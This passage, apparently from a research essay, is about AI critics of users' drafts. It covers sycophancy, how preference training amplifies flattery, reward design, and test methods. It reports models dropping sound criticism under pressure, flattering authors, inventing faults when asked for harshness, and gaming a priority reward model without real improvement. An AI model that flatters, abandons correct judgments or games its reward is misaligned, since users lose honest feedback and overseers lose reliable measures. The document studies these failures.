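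Some of these simulated users share work for a reaction, resubmit it almost unchanged, or cite praise and effort as proof of its quality. However, the 33% also covers subjects such as health and relationships, so it doesn't measure how often models abandon a sound critique. There still seems to be no multi-turn test devoted to users' own work.

No model failed to update when the user brought evidence that called for it. This result is only partly reassuring, because Pulipaka and colleagues examined one other model's conversations of this kind and found that in many of them its first answer was already right, so no update was needed.

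Telling the models to prioritize accuracy reduced how often they gave way from 33% to 5%, but it also made them colder. In conversations designed to test support, they failed to acknowledge what the user had shared 20% of the time, up from 5%. A third prompt, which asked for proportionate warmth as well as firmness, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested without making them colder. The researchers tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, an assistant can probably stand by its criticism while being kind about it.

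An assistant can keep its finding without arguing until the user agrees. If the volunteer has heard the reason and still wants to submit, the assistant can stand by its finding and help polish the budget sentence. *FIGS* counts it as a failure if a model keeps insisting after the user has declined, or refuses further help unless the user agrees.

### Brutal honesty

A request to "tear this apart" implies that the work has many faults. An assistant that accepts that premise may report suspected faults it would otherwise have dropped after checking. Nearly all of these will be false if the work is sound, though some will be real if it is weak.

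In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how users' complaints about feedback affected models' later assessments. Users described setbacks, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had missed errors, and complained that they had been reassured when they needed correction. The models could write notes for later conversations, in which they assessed 40 sound arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of the arguments with a note and about 1% without one. Three of the four other Claude models had rates between 46% and 65% with notes. Opus 4.7 also became less likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the stronger of two, choosing it in 24% of pairs instead of 55%.

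The request reached the later conversation through notes, so asking for harshness within the same conversation may have a different effect. About 92% of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. An assistant with memory should probably record only that the user likes blunt wording, because a note about strictness could change its judgment as well as its tone.

*TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting deficient AI-written peer reviews, looks for three kinds of harshness: hostile wording with no substantive criticism behind it, exaggeration of minor flaws, and standards stricter than the field's. The plain critique written for the charity's director avoids all three. The assistant could make it blunter without overstating the faults by opening with "Don't submit this", but "This is hopeless" would change the verdict.

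If the user suspects that the first critique held back, the assistant can add minor findings it left out, as long as it says they are minor. If it has nothing to add, it should say so. When a user demands brutal feedback, the honest answer may be "I looked for a serious problem and didn't find one", followed by what the assistant checked.

### Encouragement only

Some people want to hear only what works, which is often a reasonable request. Herklotz and colleagues cite research in which students wanted praise to keep them motivated. The assistant can leave faults out, but it shouldn't deny them or invent strengths. If someone shares a poem for a family scrapbook, the assistant can name the two lines that work and add, "I've kept to the strengths, as you asked." The user then knows not to take silence about the rest as approval.

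The assistant should still judge the work fully before deciding what to mention, because a request for kindness can affect its judgment too. Liang and colleagues also had users describe a painful event, such as losing a pet, and ask for kindness. When given notes from these conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. All five Claude models became more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker of two.

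Whether the assistant can stay silent about a fault depends on what happens if the fault remains. *FIGS* uses severity levels to vary its test conversations, but they also offer a rough guide here. The lowest level covers hobbies and small choices with no more than about $25 at stake, no deadline within a week, and nobody else affected. The highest covers losses above $1,000, legal liability, and serious risks to someone's career, reputation or safety. An assistant could reasonably give only encouragement when asked to at the lowest level, and still mention a main fault at the highest. In between, it could say it has a concern and ask whether the user wants to hear it.

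The charity could miss out on £40,000, and the deadline may be tonight, so the assistant should give the volunteer at least a one-sentence warning: "I'm happy to focus on the strengths, but you should know before you submit that the summary doesn't answer the funder's questions." If the volunteer already knows this, the assistant can return to the strengths.

When a mistake could harm other people, the author can't waive the warning for them. If a foraging leaflet describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, the assistant should say so, however gently the author wants to be treated, and shouldn't call the leaflet ready until the error is corrected.

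### Revised drafts

An assistant reviewing a second draft can easily approve it because the author has worked on it, or find new faults because the author has asked for feedback again.

An assistant can approve a revision too easily. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which AI reviewers generally gave revised papers higher scores. For 22 papers, people checked 174 issues that the reviewers no longer raised after revision and that a change of text could have fixed. The revisions had dealt with only 81 (47%). An assistant may therefore drop a criticism without having checked that the author fixed the problem.

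Overall scores are also an unreliable basis for praising progress. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write projects and grade them over three rounds. The average score rose from 59% to 76%, mostly after the first revision. But about half of the difference between rounds was within the grader's noise, and a grader that marked the same final project three times gave scores almost 4 points apart on average. Revision also helped without feedback. With one model excluded, writers reached an average of 74% without feedback and 78% with it.

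Later rounds of revision may bring less improvement, and some faults may hardly improve. Most of the 12 AI-run economics projects in *HLER* (2026) levelled off after two or three rounds. Average scores out of ten rose by 2.1 points for clarity but only 0.3 for novelty. AI models both wrote and judged the work in this study and in Alexander's, so people's drafts may develop differently. Still, if a story's main problem is its premise, the assistant should say so before the author spends three drafts polishing sentences.

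A critic can also be impossible to satisfy. Li and colleagues found that papers about the risks and failures of AI models kept getting low scores through five revisions, although human reviewers had accepted several of them. If the assistant still has the same objection after several serious attempts to address it, it should check whether its standard suits that kind of work.

When reviewing a new draft, the assistant can start with the main faults from its last critique. It says whether the author has fixed each one, partly fixed it or left it, and quotes the new wording. It then looks for faults that the revision introduced. If it notices a main fault it missed the first time, it should raise it and admit the oversight, but it can leave out new minor points unless the author wants them. Once no main fault remains, it should call the draft "ready", even if it can think of further improvements.

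Students in *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2025) wanted the tone of AI feedback to take their revision history into account. The assistant can do that by giving specific credit for what has improved, while still saying which faults remain.

Suppose the volunteer replies to the first critique, "The funder now asks about measuring results on a separate form. Anyway, we spent weeks on this, and I think it's ready."

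"Thanks, I didn't know about the form," the assistant answers. "The summary doesn't need a measure of success, then. I understand you've put weeks into it, but it still leaves out what happens in the workshops and who takes part, so it isn't ready yet."

An hour later, the volunteer sends a new second sentence: "Through innovative workshops, thirty young people aged 11 to 16 will build lasting skills and confidence."

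"The number and ages of the young people are clear now, but the funder still can't tell what they will do," the assistant writes. "Once you add that, the summary will be ready."

The volunteer adds, "They will spend ten Saturdays planting and looking after a wildlife garden."

"That answers it. The summary is ready to submit. You could cut 'innovative', but you don't have to."

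## Training an assistant to criticise honestly

The volunteer ended up with a better summary because the assistant stood by its criticism until the draft addressed it. Assistants often fail to do this, partly because of how developers train them.

### How a slight preference for kindness grows

Preference training usually takes three steps. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, which can score any answer. They then train the assistant to write answers that score higher.

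Suppose raters see two critiques of the charity's first draft. The frank one says the summary isn't ready, and the kind one says it is in great shape. The raters haven't read the funder's instructions, and 55% of them choose the kind one. The usual type of reward model turns that small majority into a difference in score:

*r(kind) − r(frank) = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20*

The last step makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version, in which the chance of each answer *y* after training is

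*π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(β r(y))*

*π₀(y)* is the chance of *y* before training, and *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The table applies this to an assistant that could give either critique.

| Strength of training (*β*) | Share of kind critiques, starting from 50% | Share of kind critiques, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 88% | 7.0% |

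Raters' slight preference for flattery can become a strong habit in the assistant, though it has much less effect on a model that already rarely flattered. Developers can also have the assistant draft several critiques and send only the highest-scoring one. If half of all drafts are kind and every kind draft outscores every frank one, the best of four will be kind 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

The strength of raters' preferences matters too. Suppose the kind critique gets 55% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 10% in the tenth, where the raters have checked the funder's instructions and can see that the praise is false. The kind critique then scores 0.20 higher than the frank one in each of the nine comparisons and 2.20 lower in the tenth. The average difference is (9 × 0.20 − 2.20) / 10, or about −0.04, which slightly favours the frank critique. A few well-informed comparisons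 can therefore offset many careless ones, at least if the reward model fits the raters' choices closely.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a message also rates the answers to it, because that person may share the mistake in the message. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from authors are a particularly poor guide for training a critic.

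### What raters prefer in practice

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the early evidence. Five assistants gave more positive feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when users said they liked or had written them. The researchers also examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although truthfulness also helped. Any single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6%, so the 55% in the example is realistic.

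Preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers with the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score answers to factual questions in which the user held a mistaken belief. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

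Newer work from Meta suggests that raters have only a weak general preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. The raters were crowdworkers playing the part of the user (HH-RLHF), visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena), and people in five countries recruited to represent diverse values (Community Alignment). The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one.

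| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Something valid about their own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Something unverifiable about their own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Something invalid about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement was justified, which weakens the claim that raters simply like flattery. But even a weak preference can do damage. The example began with a gap of ten points, about the same as in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model that is often rewarded for justified agreement may also learn to agree in general. They didn't train any models on these comparisons, so they can't say how much sycophancy would result.

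Better ratings would not remove all sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of fairly small models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. Accepting an author's opinion of a draft may therefore be a different problem from giving in when the author complains.

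### Rewards for priority, specificity and actionability

Instead of asking raters which critique they prefer, developers can reward the qualities a critique should have. Stahl and colleagues did this for stories with three reward models. The first scores priority, or whether the feedback addresses the story's biggest problem. The second scores specificity, meaning whether the feedback fits this story and no other. The third scores actionability, or whether following the advice would improve the story. Each learned from the human ratings in the StoryFeedback dataset. The overall reward is the average:

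*R = (priority + specificity + actionability) / 3*

The model writes several critiques of the same story and learns from how they compare. Each critique's advantage is

*Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

If four critiques receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.112. The best critique's advantage is (0.9 − 0.75) / 0.112, or about 1.34, and the others' advantages are about 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two critiques more likely and the last two less likely. Rewards of 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16 would give exactly the same advantages, so the model can learn from the least bad of four poor critiques. Stahl and colleagues used groups of eight and a variant of this method that corrects a length-related bias, so their calculations differed in detail.

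Five people rated the results from 1 to 5. Constructiveness was their overall judgment of how helpful the feedback was.

| Model | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma 2 trained on all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma 2 trained on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
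| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Both trained versions were significantly more constructive than the untrained one, but the single reward worked better than the three together. The priority column shows a likely reason. Training on all three rewards greatly raised the priority reward model's scores, for example from 0.668 to 0.930 on StoryFeedback, but human ratings of priority barely changed (4.23 to 4.24). The assistant seems to have learned to raise this score without getting better at finding the main problem. The priority reward model was also the least accurate of the three. In its first test, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.54, compared with 0.65 for actionability and 0.87 for specificity.

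The researchers also trained versions with some of the rewards removed, and the results support the same conclusion. Three larger language models compared the feedback from eight versions on three sets of stories. The version trained on priority alone had the highest priority scores on all three sets, but the judges ranked it last on two sets and sixth on the third. The version trained on actionability alone came first on all three.

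Finding the main fault still seems important, because people's ratings of priority strongly predicted their ratings of constructiveness, second only to actionability. The ablation shows that a poor measure of an important quality can be a worse training target than a good measure of a related one. Training on actionability also raised people's ratings of priority, possibly because a critic has to understand a problem to suggest a workable change. The judges may also favour feedback with concrete suggestions, whether or not those suggestions are right.

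Averaging the scores can also hide differences in priority. A comment on the charity's use of "innovative" might score 0.2 for priority and 0.9 for each of the other two qualities. A comment that the activities are missing might score 0.9 for priority but only 0.6 and 0.5 for the others, because only the charity knows what to add. Both average 0.67, so the training would treat the trivial comment and the main one as equally good.

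The reward also has no term for truthfulness, so an invented fault could still score well if it is specific and easy to act on. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but note that only 2.8% of the feedback from their approach got the lowest rating for constructiveness, compared with 3.9% before training. The reward has no term for fitting praise either, because the researchers could assess that on only one of their three sets of stories. A reply that correctly calls a story perfect offers nothing to act on and little specific to the story, so it would probably score badly. Training on this reward could therefore teach a critic to find fault with everything.

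*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) offers a partial remedy for essays. One of its scorers checks validity, meaning whether a comment follows from the marking guide's description of the score in question. In the charity's case, the funder's instructions could serve as the guide. But this scorer receives only the guide and the comment, not the essay, so it can't detect whether the comment misquotes the work. A truthfulness term for critiques would also have to check each finding against the text.

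The five raters, all native English speakers, often disagreed, and all the stories were in English. Stahl and colleagues warn that such training may impose one culture's idea of good writing and suppress dialects or unfamiliar ways of telling a story. Each training run took 16 to 22 hours on four high-end graphics processors, which is a modest cost for a company, but someone first has to pay for the human ratings.

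### Rewarding the revised draft

A critique is meant to improve the work, so developers can reward it by how much the work improves. In *Closing the Loop*, Nair, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this with letters about the minimum wage that students had written for an economics course. Their model wrote several critiques of each letter. A second model, trained on real students' revisions, revised the letter in response to each critique, and GPT-4 graded the revisions. The first model learned to prefer the critique that led to the best revision over the one that led to the worst.

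In a test with a different simulated student, letters revised with this model's feedback averaged up to 80.0 out of 100. Those revised with feedback from GPT-4, which had seen examples of students' comments on each other's work, averaged 77.0. But a model that had only learned to imitate such comments reached 79.4, so rewarding the revision added little. Further rounds of training didn't raise the average above 80.0.

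As training went on, the critiques contained less praise. Nair and colleagues consider this a good sign because earlier research found that praise has little effect on performance. However, a simulated student can't lose heart, so the reward doesn't count encouragement that keeps a real author working. The simulated students also carried out fewer of the suggested changes than real ones did (1.1 to 3.6 per letter, against 4.5) and often made changes nobody had suggested. A critic trained on them may therefore learn to give feedback that suits simulated students better than real ones.

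This approach has succeeded most clearly in mathematics, where a program can check the revised answer. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics trained this way raised another model's success on problems from a difficult contest by about 7%. *Critique-RL* (2025) also trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, which resembles giving a verdict. Partway through the second round of training, a small critic did this with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for one that had only imitated examples. The share of problems solved was 36.9% without a critic, 44.2% with the imitating critic, and 49.5% with the partly trained *Critique-RL* critic.

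A grant summary has no single correct answer to check a critique against. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) avoids needing one by rewarding a critique according to how often a judge prefers the revised answer to the original. But if a simulated charity responded to a critique by inventing a detail such as "40 young people aged 11 to 16", the judge would probably prefer the new summary, and the critic would earn a reward for encouraging a falsehood. To prevent this, the simulated charity would need a list of true facts about the project and permission to leave a gap where the list doesn't supply a detail.

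### Examples, principles and instructions

Training a model to imitate good critiques is the simplest method, and the economics letters suggest that it can work well. Nair and colleagues used 873 comments by students, which cost far less than comments by experts. But a model copies its examples' faults as well as their strengths. In the same study, the imitating model led to better revisions than GPT-4 did but scored lower on teaching qualities such as encouraging students to think for themselves. If the examples come from teachers who hold back criticism from minority students, the model may learn to do the same.

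Training with written principles requires fewer human ratings, because a language model can apply the principles to thousands of answers. However, their wording can reintroduce flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to turn 20 values into marking guides without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the guide for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

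The researchers then trained a small model on each guide and on its opposite. Models trained towards a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained against it. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause trouble; among 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. So principles don't generally produce flattery, but a developer who wants a supportive critic has to define support as something other than agreement. "Name the most serious fault, and treat the author with respect" leaves less room for that mistake, though nobody seems to have tested such a principle on critiques.

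The easiest remedy is a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that a short instruction not to accept false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs worked better than elaborate reasoning procedures in seven of eight model versions. In the ego-validation category, the short instruction reduced the severity of sycophancy by 60.9%. Naveed and Fain's objective persona, which also relied only on instructions, reduced agreement with users' stated views on one test from the default 71.7% to 54.8%.

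However, banning flattery doesn't help a model notice that a measure of success is missing. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective persona did not detectably improve people's emails, and people who discussed policy with it found it less respectful. Fixed instructions also suit some authors better than others. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, which describes a writing tool, concludes that users should be able to choose how specific the feedback is.

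### Excessive criticism

Each of these remedies can go too far. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty *λ* from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

*corrected reward = r − λ, if the answer endorses a false belief*

In the charity example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the kind critique's advantage, so training would leave the share of kind critiques at 50%. A penalty of 0.50 would cut that share to about 18% when *β* is 5. That would be welcome here because the praise is false. But if the detector misclassified sincere praise of a good draft as flattery, the same penalty would teach the assistant to withhold deserved praise. Shapira and colleagues describe the penalty mathematically and haven't trained a model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

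An assistant trained to resist pressure can also become stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that training and prompting methods that make models resist unsupported pressure often make them worse at accepting real evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the same concern, that a model may look less sycophantic partly because it is less likely to revise any answer. Such an assistant might insist on a measure of success even after the volunteer explained that the funder now asks for it on a separate form.

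The trade-off may be avoidable. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in and correcting oneself look like the same tendency when a model has to reply before it finishes reasoning. With enough room to reason, the two become distinct, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Letting a critic reread the draft before it answers an objection may therefore help more than training it to hold firm. Training should also reward the critic for changing its mind when an objection is justified and for saying "ready" when a draft is sound.

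### A proposal for adding culture

No study seems to have trained a critic to keep its judgment fixed while adapting its delivery across cultures. This section proposes a way to do so, though researchers have tried some parts of it separately.

Training an assistant to criticise honestly starts with choosing who rates its answers. A developer could recruit raters from several countries, language communities and professions, including people who will use the assistant. Of the three collections of comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the one with raters from five countries showed the weakest preference for agreement. This suggests that a mix of countries may help, but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differed in their questions, instructions and methods.

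Averaging these raters' scores would discard much of the information in them. Suppose one group gives a plain critique 0.9 and a gentle one 0.5, and another group does the reverse. If the groups are equal in size, both critiques average 0.7 and training favours neither style. If one group is larger, the model learns to give everyone that group's preferred style. The developer should keep the groups' scores separate and train the model to adapt its delivery to information about the recipient, above all a stated preference. Nationality would be a poor way to define the groups, since people within a country differ so much.

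The next part is to score judgment and delivery separately. People who know the field would score the verdict, the main findings and their order. They would see the work, its purpose and its audience, but nothing about the author. People like the intended recipients would score the delivery. They would say whether they found the critique respectful and what they thought its verdict was, before seeing the intended verdict. A gentle critique would fail if it left them believing that a draft was ready when it wasn't, even if they liked the critique.

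Combining the scores for judgment and delivery works better if the reward counts delivery only for critiques that score at least 0.7 for judgment. Otherwise, good delivery can make up for a false verdict. For example, a flattering critique with 0.5 for judgment and 1.0 for delivery would beat an honest one with 0.8 and 0.6, whether the scores are averaged (0.75 against 0.70) or multiplied (0.50 against 0.48). With the minimum, the flattering critique would get no credit for its delivery.

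The last part is a penalty when the verdict changes with the recipient:

*reward = judgment + w × delivery − λ × change*

Here *w* is the weight given to delivery, and *change* is 1 if the verdict on the same work, for the same purpose and audience, differs when only the recipient's details differ, and 0 otherwise. The developer could also penalise changes to the main findings and their order, because a critic can keep its verdict and still withhold a serious fault.

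The closest method that researchers have tried is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that two versions of it reduced sycophancy about equally well. The method takes fairly little effort because the model's own answers to the plain question serve as the training examples. But if a model already flatters everyone, consistency training will only make it flatter them evenly. For the same reason, the penalty needs to be combined with the judgment score, because a critic that called every draft "nearly there" would never be penalised.

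In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) report a more serious difficulty. They trained two small models with four such methods on multiple-choice questions where the user suggested an answer. The models became less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but their tendency to follow correct ones fell by about as much. The improvement was also usually much smaller when the suggestion came after the answer options instead of before the question, where it had been in training.

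A critic trained to ignore "I'm Japanese" might therefore also ignore "this is for a Japanese magazine", which ought to affect its judgment. It might also ignore a detail at the start of a message but be swayed by the same detail in a signature. The training would need pairs in which the verdict should stay the same and pairs in which it should change, with the details in different places. For example, the charity's summary should get the same verdict whether it comes from Seoul or Sydney, but should no longer be faulted over a question that the funder has dropped. Even this may not be enough, because when Gupta and colleagues made one method's training depend on whether the suggestion was correct, this mainly weakened the improvement.

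Developers can avoid part of the problem by having the assistant judge the work before it sees any information about the recipient. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. The penalty would then apply mainly to the delivery step, where the assistant could still turn "not ready" into "almost ready" when asked for gentle wording.

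## Testing whether the criticism is honest, useful and respectful

A developer can't tell from training scores whether an AI critic criticises well. Stahl and colleagues' version of Gemma 2 earned much higher priority scores from a reward model, but people saw almost no improvement. Pulipaka and colleagues offer FIGS for testing only, because a model trained on its scores would learn to satisfy the judge and might not behave any better. A good test therefore uses works and scorers that were not used in training. Developers can start with comparisons that need no human readers, then have people assess only the assistants that pass.

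### The same work, liked or disliked

SycophancyEval, a set of tests by Sharma and colleagues, includes a simple paired test of feedback. Testers ask an assistant to comment on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution. They then submit the same piece with one added statement, such as "I really like the poem" or "I did not write the poem", and use another model to judge whether the new reply or the original is more positive. The work is identical each time, so its quality can't explain a consistent difference.

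Naveed and Fain ran this test in 2026 on their four personas. The table shows how often the added statement made the feedback more positive, excluding ties.

| Persona | User says they like it | User says they wrote it | User says they didn't write it | User says they dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 94.7% | 79.5% | 45.6% | 2.2% |
| Objective | 65.2% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 7.1% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 91.6% | 81.1% | 39.1% | 0.8% |
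| Hard-sycophantic | 90.4% | 80.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

If a statement had no effect, each of the two replies would be equally likely to be judged more positive, so the neutral mark is 50%. The judge made every comparison twice, with the order reversed, so that favouring whichever reply came first would not distort the result. "I really like" made the default assistant's feedback more positive about 18 times as often as it made it more negative. For the objective persona, the ratio was about two to one.

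The objective persona did much worse when the user disliked the work, becoming more negative in 93% of comparisons. A developer who tested only for flattery would miss this failure, which matters for someone who has lost faith in a good draft and needs to hear that it is good.

The hard-sycophantic persona gave up correct factual answers far more readily than the default one, but it scored no worse on this test. Testing whether an assistant keeps its correct answers therefore can't replace testing its feedback.

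The test has a weakness when applied to critiques, because "more positive" can describe either the verdict or the delivery. An assistant that thanks the author but finds the same faults could look biased, and a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a reversed verdict. Testers should record each critique's verdict and main findings, and count how often these change.

Testers should also submit some works twice unchanged, since a model's answers vary by chance. If the verdict changes in 6% of identical pairs and in 20% of pairs where one submission adds "I really like it", they can attribute only about 14 percentage points to the statement.

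### Planted flaws and sound work

An assistant can treat everyone alike and still be wrong about the work, so testers also need works whose faults they know. They can start with works that experts consider ready and plant a flaw in a copy of each, much as StoryFeedback deliberately damaged short stories. Experts should then judge whether each flaw would ruin the work, weaken it or hardly matter.

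For example, a tester could start with a grant summary that answers all three of the funder's questions and make three flawed copies. The first would omit the sentence about measuring results, which would probably get the application rejected. The second would misspell "workshops", which would hardly matter. The third would have both flaws, to check that the assistant raises the missing sentence first.

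The undamaged originals belong in the test too, because otherwise an assistant could do well by condemning everything. Suppose that four assistants each review 100 works with a serious flaw and 100 sound ones:

| Assistant | Flawed works called "not ready" | Sound works called "not ready" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Condemns everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Lenient | 55 | 2 | 53 |
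| Careful | 80 | 10 | 70 |

The difference gives no credit for indiscriminate praise or blame. But it weights missed flaws and false alarms equally, even though one often does more harm than the other. A missed flaw could cost the charity £40,000, while a false alarm might waste an evening. Developers should therefore publish both columns and report how often the assistant named the planted flaw, since it can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

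When an AI assistant criticizes a work that experts judged sound, the experts may have missed a real fault, so they should check a sample of these complaints against the text. The test should also include drafts in which editors found real faults, since AI reviewers tend to do worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

### The same report in English and Japanese

Next, testers can change the user's language or stated identity while keeping the work, its purpose and its audience the same. They score the verdict and findings separately from the delivery, which is allowed to differ.

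Imagine 200 reports, each with one main flaw. The assistant reviews every report once in each language:

| | Flaw named in Japanese | Flaw not named in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw named in English** | 120 | 34 |
| **Flaw not named in English** | 10 | 36 |

The assistant names the flaw in 154 reports in English (77%) and 130 in Japanese (65%). McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this gap. It uses only the 44 reports on which the two critiques disagree, because the other 156 don't favour either language:

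*χ² = (34 − 10)² / (34 + 10) = 576 / 44 ≈ 13.1*

If language made no difference, those 44 reports would split roughly evenly, like 44 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 would happen only about four times in 10,000. This is strong evidence that this assistant names the main flaw more often in English. The gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18.

Counting disagreements alone would not have shown this, because an assistant that reviews the same report twice in English will also sometimes name a flaw only once. Those chance disagreements should split evenly between the two sides. If the split had been 24 to 20, the statistic would have been only 0.36, which isn't significant. But the true gap could still have been as large as 8 points in favour of English, so a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the assistant treats the languages alike.

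A developer who compares 20 languages or identities in this way should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold, and so needs a stricter threshold. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) corrected for this in six comparisons using McNemar's test, and five of the differences remained significant.

There is little evidence on whether stating a user's nationality changes a model's feedback. In a small experiment, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence stating the user's country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany or China) to requests for advice. The models' replies scored about the same on every measure of sycophancy. This is mildly reassuring, but the replies were not critiques, and Tan and colleagues found that labels such as "Black" or "English language learner" changed models' feedback on essays.

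### What multilingual studies have found

*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares languages directly. The researchers took 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. In six languages, they told three models that "one of my friends" held the opinion and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. The table shows how often each model agreed.

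| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The differences are large. For about a third of the opinions, GPT-4o mini agreed in only one language. But the differences don't follow a simple division between blunt and polite cultures. Gemini agreed more than 20 times as often in French as in Portuguese, and GPT-4o mini agreed equally often in Chinese, French and English. The researchers suggest that the models picked up cultural and religious attitudes from their training data.

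The study provides only limited evidence about critiques because nobody in it asked for feedback on a piece of work. All three models are small, fast versions from 2024. The opinions belonged to a friend, so agreeing with them didn't directly flatter the user, and some were reasonable, such as that men and women should have equal rights.

*Extending Beacon to Hindi* is closer to a standard sycophancy test, and it found more sycophancy in Hindi than in English. The researchers adapted the prompts to Indian culture as well as translating them, so differences in content may explain some of the gap. They call their findings preliminary.

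### Giving in or not knowing

An assistant that fails to mention a flaw only when working in Japanese may be sparing the author's feelings, or it may read or write Japanese less well. Pokharel and Agrawal separated these explanations for factual questions in October 2026. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then challenged each answer without suggesting another. They call it true sycophancy when a model drops a correct answer, and uninformed deference when the answer it drops was already wrong.

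These are the results in English and Japanese on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions:

| Model | Correct at first, English | Correct at first, Japanese | Correct answers dropped, English | Correct answers dropped, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 37% | 51% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70% | 60% | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 76% | 26% | 23% |

Qwen answered more questions correctly in English but abandoned its correct answers much more readily in that language. Ability in a language and a tendency to give in can therefore vary separately, which a single sycophancy score would hide. For Llama, 41% of all challenges on these questions produced uninformed deference and 23% produced true sycophancy. When the three models dropped a wrong answer, they switched to a correct one 40 to 45% of the time, so counting every change as a failure would be misleading.

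For the 34 reports whose flaw the assistant named only in English, testers can similarly check whether it missed the flaw in Japanese or left it out. They could ask it, in Japanese, to list every fault for an editor who will not pass the list on to the author. If the flaw appears in that list but not in the critique, the assistant probably noticed it and left it out. If it appears in neither, the assistant may not have noticed it. Testers need to make each request several times, because the assistant can also mention or omit a flaw by chance.

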